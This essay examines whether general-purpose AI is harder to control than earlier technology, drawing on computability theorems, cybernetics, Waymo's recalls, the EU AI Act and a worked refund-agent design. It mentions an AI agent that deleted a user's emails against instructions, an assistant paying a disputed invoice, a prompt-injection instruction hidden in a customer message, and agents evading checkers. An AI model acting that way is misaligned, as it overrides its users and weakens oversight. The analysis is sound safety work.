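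Still, Vacura is right that AI differs from earlier technologies. Winner complained that each person understands only a few of the machines around them, but a herder who didn't understand a snowmobile could take it to a mechanic who did. Even the developers of a large neural network, who know how they trained it, often can't reconstruct why it gave a particular answer. Researchers are trying to make such systems easier to explain, and this difference will shrink to the extent that they succeed.

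Vacura compares modern AI to a dog, which people breed and train for their own purposes without being able to predict it completely. The comparison makes AI look less novel. If dogs count as technology, then for thousands of years people have used a technology that chooses its own actions, and have managed it fairly well with training, leashes and fences. However, a dog's abilities are limited and familiar, and a new owner can learn from previous owners. An AI agent with access to a company's accounts can do many more things, and an update may change its behaviour before its users have got used to it.

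### Out of whose control?

Some critics think that talk of uncontrollable machines distracts attention from the people who control them. In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) sort views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it has values built into it. The instrumental view is that AI is value-free and people can control it. Determinists agree that it is value-free but think people can't control it. What Hipólito and Podosky call substantialism is the view that AI has values built into it and people can't control it, which is close to Ellul's view of technique.

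Hipólito and Podosky defend the remaining combination, that AI is value-laden but controllable, which they call critical theory. They think AI seems out of control because the organisations controlling it may not act in the public interest. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending whom Winner quotes, made a similar objection to the idea of runaway weapons, writing that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, showed the danger of forgetting this when, after the Second World War, he blamed runaway technology for part of what the Nazi regime had done.

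This explanation fits social media well, since a feed that keeps people watching longer than they meant to may be working just as the company wants. But it doesn't fit the AI agent that deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it not to act without permission. The deletion served no powerful interest, and the agent's own user was trying to stop it. A person can therefore lose control of a device even when nobody is abusing their power over anyone else.

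### What is left of the contrast

Users could mostly control earlier technologies as devices, but often nobody controlled how those technologies affected society. AI would therefore not be the first technology to change society in ways that nobody chose. The argument that generality makes AI harder to control than earlier technologies has to be about control of the AI system itself.

Even there, the second premise is wrong about why people succeeded. Car designers couldn't have foreseen every icy bend or every child running into the road, and they didn't need to, because a driver would be there to see the danger and respond. Industrial robots have no driver, so engineers plan their movements in advance and keep their work repetitive. In both cases people decided how the machine would respond, either on the spot or beforehand.

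A general-purpose agent working without supervision has no one steering it and no complete plan to follow. When it meets something unexpected, it has to work out its own response, which its developers may be unable to explain even afterwards. This is the valid part of the contrast with earlier technologies. It depends on autonomy as well as generality, and it becomes much weaker if a person approves each important step.

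Such an agent also makes it harder to separate control of the device from control of its effects. Snowmobiles changed Sámi society only through many decisions by herders, who had at least some chance to notice the changes and reconsider. An agent that can send messages and spend money can affect other people through its own choices, perhaps before anyone has reviewed those choices.

Generality also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. People gradually learned what cars do to a town, and much of that knowledge was useful in the next town. Experience with one use of a general-purpose system applies less well to other uses, so people can again know very little about its effects when the system is already widespread and expensive to change.

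## Whether control requires prediction, and what the theorems rule out

If experience with one use of a general-purpose system is a weak guide to the next, people could try to check the system itself before they use it. Some computer scientists argue that mathematics rules this out. If they are right, better tests won't help, because nobody can foresee what such a system will do even in principle. The argument that generality makes AI harder to control also assumes that people can't steer what they can't foresee. Thermostats give some reason to doubt this, since they control a room's temperature without predicting the weather.

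### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to its last result never does. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program answers this only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year might finish later.

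Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite. The program would run forever if the checker answered "stops", and stop if it answered "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author can look up the entry for their own book and do the reverse.

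In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If the answer to a yes-or-no question about behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer it correctly for all programs. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples of behavioural questions that would matter to a business: whether an AI agent uses only approved connections to other software, and whether it stays within its refund limit.

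### A proof about containing superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021, apply these results to AI. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that can tell whether any program, given any input, will harm people. The proof that there is no such checker is short:

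1. Take any program and an input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs the original one, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people only if the original one finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. A perfect harm checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether the original one finishes.
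5. That would solve the halting problem, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a computer can run, and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. The first part is hard to dispute, but it is also true of an ordinary laptop, and none of the five steps depends on the machine being intelligent.

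Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. People run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people feel safe enough to open apps anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues question whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is sensible, but it rests on what such a machine might be like, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

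Alfonseca and colleagues use a very demanding definition of containment, in which the strategy must let through everything harmless as well as stop everything harmful. Their proof rules out only a strategy that never makes a mistake in either direction. A guard who lets nobody into a building will keep out every burglar, and one who admits only a few well-known people will do nearly as well, though he will turn away many honest visitors. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that isolating a superintelligence completely would waste its benefits. But many strategies lie between complete isolation and perfect judgement, and the theorem doesn't show how much usefulness each would sacrifice.

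### Narrow programs and programs built for checking

These theorems also apply to narrow programs, so they don't explain why general-purpose AI is hard to control. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program does a single job, and a student could write it in an afternoon. But it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved as of November 2026. Alfonseca and colleagues mention even simpler machines, with only five working states. One ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and in 2016 researchers had still not proved whether about 40 others would ever stop.

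The difficulty comes from asking for one method that works on every program in a language that can express any computation. Engineers rarely need such a method, because they can choose which program to write. Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they stress that this limit concerns arbitrary systems. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This would allow an unlimited number of systems with a guarantee, though there would still be many others that nobody could be sure about.

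Melo and colleagues also want AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network does, since it performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. In theory somebody could therefore test it on every possible input, although an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, has around 10^301 possible values. A method that takes less computation is to add a second program that checks each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This guarantee no longer holds when developers run the model in a loop to make an agent, because the loop may never end and the second program has only checked single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

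A step limit wouldn't have helped the company whose office assistant paid a disputed invoice, since the assistant needed only a few steps to do it. The judging program would have had to detect that the payment was wrong. Melo and colleagues concede that halting only makes alignment checkable and doesn't produce it, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Bostrom and Yudkowsky left much the same thing undefined when they asked for results that don't harm people. Generality makes the definition harder to write, because it has to cover everything the system might do, but this is a problem of specification and has little to do with the halting problem.

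Pérez-Acle works out what a gatekeeper could still achieve if an AI assistant submitted programs for approval. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no set of machine-checkable rules will clear every safe program. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, the gatekeeper can't always confirm either obedience or violation, because a customer who has waited a year may get a reply tomorrow. A time limit makes all such rules checkable, but a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on some programs, so it may be too slow to be useful. A gatekeeper can also settle for a list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, and use its discretion about the rest.

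In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. This finding is less reassuring for programs written by an AI system that has some reason to get past the checker than for programs that nobody designed to deceive.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) tries to show that generality itself rules out any guarantee of safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify a fixed, finite system at one moment, though this might be impractical, but argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will remain safe after it next rewrites itself. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain verified, and Gumbau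 Mezquita classifies such a system as narrow.

This conclusion depends heavily on the definition of "general", which here means able to express any computation and to modify itself without limit. The theorem is therefore about self-modification, which is a different property from breadth of tasks. A language model can translate, write code and arrange meetings with fixed weights, while a program that keeps rewriting its own chess strategy can still only play chess. The theorem matters most for AI that helps to build its own successors, as some developers' models now do. Even there, people could refuse any change without a proof of safety. They would lose some harmless improvements, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as a sacrifice of generality, but the theorem doesn't show how large that loss would be.

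Adding an AI supervisor doesn't remove the limit. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be general and would need its own supervisor. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a related proof that an AI accurate and trusted at checking programs for harmful states can't be a human-level reasoner at that task. A company might still accept such a checker if it handled most cases and referred the rest to a person.

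Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, also use the halting problem to argue that full control of sufficiently general AI is impossible. They still expect some "soft controllability" to remain, and suggest using varied AI agents to counterbalance one another. How much the impossibility matters in practice depends largely on what "full" means, since few people have full control of anything they use, including cars.

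### Predicting something smarter

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a separate argument that doesn't need the halting problem. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

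The word "all" matters here, because a weak chess player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as recapturing a queen, without being nearly as good. People can also use machines to predict. Someone with a copy of a chess program can often learn its next move by running the copy first, without becoming a strong player. A copy helps less when an agent's next step depends on an email that hasn't arrived yet.

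Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict a smarter system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between, just as they can predict how common physical processes will turn out without following each atom. Deep Blue's programmers could do this. He also points out that a narrow system can surprise people even if it is less capable than they are overall, because it searches among possibilities that they find hard to explore. So this argument doesn't apply only to general systems either. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, though people can still make it safer.

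In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy goes further and argues that the control problem is unsolvable, with a paradox as part of the proof. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying, so no AI can follow every order. But a sergeant who shouted this at a platoon would confuse the soldiers without losing command of them. Likewise, an AI that replied that the order made no sense, and waited for another, would still be under control in the ordinary sense. For systems that interpret orders more freely, Yampolskiy argues that people can gain safety only by giving up some control, and vice versa.

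Yampolskiy's standard throughout is 100% certainty, and he applies it to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He leaves easier cases for future work and allows that people might find a balance at which a system is very beneficial and only slightly risky. He defends the strict standard by saying that partial safety is meaningless when humanity's existence is at stake. Demanding near certainty is reasonable if a single failure could kill everyone. But a proof that nobody can reach 100% doesn't show whether they can reach 99.9999%, and a much lower figure would be enough for an office assistant.

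### Steering by correcting mistakes

People can control many things without predicting them by using feedback to correct errors after they occur. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a thermostat that keeps a water bath between 36°C and 37°C. The thermostat gets no warning that someone is about to put a cold flask in the water, but it can still correct the drop in temperature.

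Feedback also works on things that choose their own actions. A rider doesn't know what will startle a horse, but feels it swerve and uses the reins. A manager can't foresee how a new employee will deal with every customer, but can check the work and point out mistakes. This works even though the employee can do as wide a range of jobs as most AI systems and will often find ways of doing them that the manager never considered, so generality and a free choice of means don't make control impossible.

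Feedback still needs some foresight, because whoever makes a correction has to know what effect it will have. A thermostat is useless if the heater sometimes cools the water, however good its thermometer is. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful and efficient regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The model can be very crude. A rider doesn't need to understand the horse's brain but must know roughly what happens when the reins tighten. So people may not need to predict what an AI agent will do next, as long as they can predict how it will respond when they correct or stop it. The researcher whose agent deleted her emails couldn't reliably predict that response.

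Someone also has to be able to detect the error. People will quickly complain if an assistant double-books a meeting room, but they may never find out that its summaries leave out the most important objection. A wide range of tasks makes errors harder to detect, because the assistant can make them in areas where no one is looking for them or would recognise them.

Control also requires time to act. Ashby distinguishes reacting to a threat from reacting to the disaster itself. A mouse may reach its hole if it runs when it notices a cat, but it is too late to run once the cat's claws have caught it. The thermostat can wait until the water has started to cool because the water cools slowly and the heater can undo the change. An AI agent, however, may make a payment in a second or delete a file that has no backup. In those cases people need an earlier signal, such as the agent's request to use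 the payment account, so that they can respond before the money is sent.

Feedback control can never be perfect, as Ashby showed and Yampolskiy notes. A regulator that responds to errors gets its information from the errors it is meant to remove, so if it removed them all it would have nothing to respond to. This is acceptable in a water bath whose temperature can safely vary by a degree. Feedback is a poor method only where even the first mistake would be unacceptable, and an AI system's access to the world largely determines how often that is the case.

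### How much variety a controller needs

Even where people detect errors in time, they may not have the right response available. Ashby's law of requisite variety puts a number on this problem. Imagine a table with a row for each kind of disturbance, a column for each response and the resulting outcome in each cell. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then

number of kinds of outcome ≥ number of kinds of disturbance ÷ number of responses.

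Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a press photographer whose subjects need 20 different combinations of exposure and distance must have a camera with at least 20 settings to photograph them all equally well.

Suppose an office assistant can run into 64 kinds of trouble and its supervisor has eight possible responses, such as refusing a request, asking for more information or passing the matter to the finance department. Suppose also that, under any one response, no two kinds of trouble lead to the same outcome. Each response can then produce a given outcome, such as "the supplier gets the right amount on time", for at most one kind of trouble, so the supervisor can steer at most eight kinds of trouble to that outcome. The 64 kinds of trouble will therefore produce at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 kinds of outcome, however skilful the supervisor is.

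| Situation | Kinds of disturbance | Responses | Fewest kinds of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assistant | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| The assistant takes on purchasing and customer complaints | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| The assistant can send only a few standard forms | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| The supervisor of the original assistant learns more responses | 64 | 32 | 2 |

A wider domain raises the number of disturbances, and a restricted interface lowers it. The figures are minimums, so the actual number of outcomes may be higher. But the law concerns only the number of kinds of outcome, not how good or bad they are, so the company might find all eight acceptable.

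The formula holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response stays the same, and often they don't. A tortoise's shell responds the same way to a bite and a falling stone, and the tortoise survives both. If each outcome could appear up to four times in a column, the original assistant's minimum would fall from eight kinds of outcome to 64 ÷ (8 × 4) = 2. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet copes with a complicated environment. The popular version of the law, that a controller must always have as much variety as whatever disturbs it, is wrong because it overlooks this condition.

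An off switch relies on the same exception. If an assistant has only drafted some messages, switching it off leads to the same outcome whatever was about to go wrong, so one response handles all 64 kinds of trouble, or all 512. But if it has already paid one supplier, promised another a discount and cancelled a delivery, the problems left after switching it off depend on what it did, and each needs its own response. Holding the assistant's actions as drafts until a person releases them would keep the switch effective, but would slow the work.

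## Whether product design can keep a general system within bounds

Holding an assistant's actions as drafts is part of a much older method of designing products, which manufacturers use to make ovens, lifts and aeroplanes acceptably safe without predicting everything their customers will do. If the same method works for general-purpose AI, the fourth premise of the generality argument, that no other method gives people equivalent control, is wrong.

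### How manufacturers make ordinary products safe

Suppose a company wants to sell a hedge trimmer.

1. It states the intended use (an adult cutting a hedge) and the operating domain, meaning the conditions that the machine is built for, such as dry weather.
2. Its engineers list the hazards. The blade could cut a finger, for example, or the power cable.
3. They constrain the design. If each handle has its own switch, the blade moves only while both of the user's hands are on the handles.
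4. They test the trimmer in the stated conditions.
5. They collect accident reports once it is on sale, and recall it if the reports are bad enough.

The two switches protect people even in situations that nobody listed. The blade stops whether someone reaches towards it to clear a twig or to save a bird's nest, so the engineers don't need to know the reason. This works because nearly all the injuries they worry about happen the same way, with a hand near a moving blade.

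*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety engineering as a loop that continues after a product reaches the market. The main difficulty in listing hazards is to avoid overlooking one, so firms hire experienced specialists and work through checklists. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote such a checklist for general-purpose AI but warn that it isn't exhaustive. They think it is even harder to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer in a mature industry may find the answer in a technical standard, but general-purpose AI has no agreed thresholds.

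In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) say the traditional method also assumes that a responsible person can take over, that the machine behaves the same way every time, and that engineers can define its operating conditions. They use a car's automatic emergency brake to show how these assumptions can fail. Engineers have to show that if the brake acts in any situation known to be safe, the car ends up in a situation that is also known to be safe. But they can't describe every situation on a public road. Lens flare distorts the camera image, and a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. The driver can't take over either, because the brake has to act faster than a person could.

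An emergency brake is about as narrow as AI gets, so the method runs into trouble in an open environment even without generality.

### Driverless taxis and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test of the method because they act alone but do only one kind of job. The company decides which roads the cars may use and in what weather, and it can change those limits before fixing a fault. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, recorded that all the cars recalled over flooded roads had tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development. But Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

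On ordinary streets the results are very good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, and that the overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, with none in a small sample from Austin.

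Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven far fewer miles and done less well. Waymo opened its California freeway service in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's explanation, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It let its cars back onto freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

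The same thing happened again between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain on 6 November, but three more drove into a construction area on 9 November. Another car had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the recent construction zone incidents in California involved no injuries or collisions.

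Lane closures are ordinary events, and Waymo had known about the problem since April. Its engineers had listed the hazard, changed the software and added operating rules, but the cars still drove into closed lanes. Listing a hazard therefore doesn't guarantee that engineers can prevent it, even in a narrow system with an excellent record.

People controlled the fleet much better than they controlled each car's response to cones. Keeping the cars off freeways was easy, because a map shows where the freeways are. Keeping them out of closed lanes was harder, because each car had to recognise that a lane was closed, and sometimes it failed to. A limit is much more reliable when enforcing it doesn't depend on the system's own judgement.

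A related fault led to a second recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the two November recalls each covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. In May, one of these vehicles correctly stopped for a police officer's hand signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car set off again without permission and hit another vehicle.

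### The curse of flexibility

Waymo can at least say what its cars are for, but Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, thinks general-purpose AI gives engineers much less to work with. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators and their working rules.

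Dobbe calls the problem the "curse of flexibility". A bridge designer is limited by the strength of steel, but software has no such physical limit, so its makers can always add another function. When something goes wrong, they tend to add a patch instead of reconsidering the design. Eventually the only limit is how much complexity people can understand. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when no one is clear about what a program should do, or even what it must not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because their workings are opaque and their developers want other firms to build many different products on them. The people who made the model are then far removed from those who know the places where it is used, such as nurses on a hospital ward.

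He concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, though his argument under that heading is more moderate. He says general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe "in some ways", and that in many safety-critical settings the sensible choice may be a simpler model that engineers can analyse properly. That is compatible with using a general-purpose model to draft a hospital's newsletter.

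### Testing a system with no fixed task

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a similar case about policing. They point out that a developer who builds a narrow tool has to do much of the safety work just to make it function. The developer of a face-matching system, for instance, must define a correct match, collect labelled photographs and count the errors. The developer can use the same data to check whether the system makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Because police forces use similar tools for the same task, they can also learn from each other's experience.

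A general-purpose model lets a police force skip all this. An officer can ask it to summarise a witness statement or to sort reports of vulnerable people by urgency, and each new use takes only a prompt. Nobody has to define a good summary first, and a summary can mislead without saying anything false, for example by leaving out the most important detail. Safety checks then depend on the organisation being careful enough to add them later.

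Relins and Birks also doubt that people can reserve strict checks for high-stakes uses. A supervisor may rely on a summary of an incident report to decide whether a child is in danger, even though writing the summary seemed like harmless paperwork. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods for testing them on particular police tasks, and to prefer narrow tools where practical.

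Their account of how generality weakens testing is convincing, but they go too far in saying that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears". One of their examples is a model that extracts fields from free text. A police force could take 1,000 old reports, have officers copy out the vehicle registration numbers, and count how often the model got one wrong. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, but it would know the error rate for that job. The difficulty they describe comes mostly from open-ended output, which an engineer can often replace with something easier to check.

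### What European law regulates

The European Union's AI Act follows the same approach as product safety law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law's risk levels depend on specific uses. For example, the law bans social scoring and classes software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers as high-risk. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

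A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this kind, so the Act deals with such models in a separate chapter. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The law adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computing used in training is a rough guide to a model's capability, but it gives little indication of which tools a firm will later connect to the model.

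The intended purpose becomes relevant again when someone puts the model to a particular use. An employer who adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk provider. Those duties don't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but this exemption doesn't cover systems for public authorities.

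As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's bans, duties for general-purpose models and most of its transparency rules apply, but the part that most resembles ordinary product safety does not. The amendment did bring the regulation of models and products closer together. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models.

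### A bounded product around a general model

Designers can reply to Dobbe and to Relins and Birks that a sensible firm deploys a model only as part of a product with particular tools, data and limits. Engineers can analyse the hazards of that product even if the model inside it could do many other things.

Dobbe's own account of safety supports this reply. He insists that safety is a property of a whole system, and that a system can be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. For example, weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but fresh measurements correct them and pilots know how to handle sudden changes. By the same reasoning, nobody can call a general-purpose model safe or unsafe until they know what it is connected to. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar idea when they expect people to limit the power they give AI.

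A model keeps its bias and fluency inside a product, as Relins and Birks would point out, but the harm these can do depends on where the output goes. If the software accepts only a five-digit postcode from the model, the postcode may be wrong, but the model can't use it to persuade anyone.

### How much to hand over

Researchers who study how people use computers argued about this long before language models. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes published a debate called *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once, as when they drag a file into a folder. He thought people wanted interfaces they could understand and predict, and he worried that agents would blur responsibility. Maes replied that ordinary users had too much information to handle and needed software that learned their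 habits and acted without being asked. She didn't want agents to replace direct manipulation, and she agreed that users had to understand and trust an agent enough to delegate to it.

Shneiderman later argued, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that automation and human control are two separate scales, so a product can score high on both. He thought designers were wrong to picture them as opposite ends of one line. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. His argument contradicts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less.

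The camera is a fairly easy case, though, because the photographer sees the picture immediately and can simply delete a bad one. The user of an agent that sends emails all afternoon can't check each result immediately or easily undo mistakes unless someone designs the agent to allow it. Shneiderman has shown that high automation and high control are compatible in some products, and designers have to work out which ones.

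To do that, they need to decide which parts of a job to automate. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a widely used scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). It has ten levels, and six of them are enough to show the range for a shop that handles refunds:

| Level | What the computer does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A clerk handles the whole request |
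| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refund $30", and the clerk makes the payment |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The refund goes out in an hour unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The clerk receives a notice of the payment |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Nobody at the shop is involved |

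They also divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level of automation. A shop could let software find the order and check the dates by itself, but leave the decision to a clerk. They advised designers to consider how automation affects the people involved, how reliable it is and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang applied similar thinking to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Their five levels describe the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a firm can give a very capable agent little autonomy. It can also vary autonomy within one product. With the same refund agent, the clerk might only observe a $10 refund but have to approve a $200 one.

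### A refund agent

Suppose an online shoe shop receives 100 refund requests a day and builds an agent on a general-purpose model to deal with them. The shop sets up the agent like this:

- **Permissions.** The agent can read the order in question and ask the payment system to return money to the card that paid for it. It can't see other customers' orders or pay anyone else. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.
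- **Spending cap.** The payment system refuses to refund more than the customer paid, and stops the agent's automatic refunds once they reach $4,000 in a day.
- **Reversible actions.** Each refund waits for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel it.
- **Approval step.** A clerk has to approve any refund above $50. About ten requests a day are that large.
- **Log.** The system records every message, decision and payment in a file that the agent can't change.

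These controls stop some failures completely, limit others and leave some untouched:

| Failure | What the controls do |
|---|---|
| A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger | The permissions stop it |
| A network fault makes the agent refund one order five times | The cap stops it after the full price |
| The agent misreads the sale rules and refunds hundreds of $20 items | The daily cap limits the loss, the log reveals the pattern and staff can cancel the latest payments |
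| A customer sends a faked photo of damaged $180 boots | The clerk may notice |
| The agent tells a customer that the shop will pay a medical bill | None of the controls stops it |
| The agent turns down valid requests from people who write poor English | The log contains the evidence, if anyone looks |

The payment controls are strong because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stay within its refund limit, but the payment system can enforce the limit without predicting what the agent will do. It compares the amount with the limit each time and refuses the payment if the amount is too high. The shop can therefore calculate its worst case without foreseeing what will go wrong. If staff check the log once a week, the agent can wrongly pay out at most 7 × $4,000 = $28,000 by itself, and staff can still cancel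 the last day's refunds.

The shop designed its controls to limit money going out, so they don't prevent the last two failures. A spending cap doesn't help a customer who was owed money and didn't get it, and that customer may give up. The agent can make the false promise because it can write freely to customers. The shop could restrict it to standard replies, but then the agent couldn't explain an unusual case or calm an angry customer, which may be why the shop wanted a language model.

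The same controls would have helped with the office assistant that paid a disputed invoice, but only if somebody had thought to hold payments for a day or check them against the finance department's list. A simple program can enforce "no payments above $50", just as it can enforce Waymo's ban on freeways. It can't enforce "no payments that a sensible colleague would question", which is more like the problem of the closed lanes. Engineers can turn some limits of this second kind into rules that a simple program can enforce, for example by keeping a list of disputed invoices, but they have to know that disputed invoices are a problem.

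### Approval by habit

The shop's approval step can seem safer than it is because a person makes the decision. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise it and handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. People are bad at supervising. Even a motivated person can't watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, but they need those skills most when the automation fails, probably in an unusual situation.

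Better automation can make this worse. Suppose the agent is wrong in one out of every 200 requests that reach the clerk. At ten requests a day, the clerk will see about one mistake every 20 working days, among 199 correct recommendations. A clerk who has stopped reading the requests will have almost the same record as one who reads every word. The shop could test whether the clerk is reading them by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations, as airports do with false images of weapons in baggage scans.

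Bainbridge also noticed that if a computer decides faster than people can, or weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Relins and Birks make a similar point about general-purpose AI. A police analyst who wants to verify a summary of a long case file has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. They call the combination of full automation and meaningful review incoherent.

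Checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. A clerk can compare a refund recommended by an AI agent with the order record in a minute or two, and the agent didn't write that record. Review works reasonably well when the reviewer has independent evidence and the result is small enough to inspect. It works badly for long summaries and recommendations, which usually meet neither condition.

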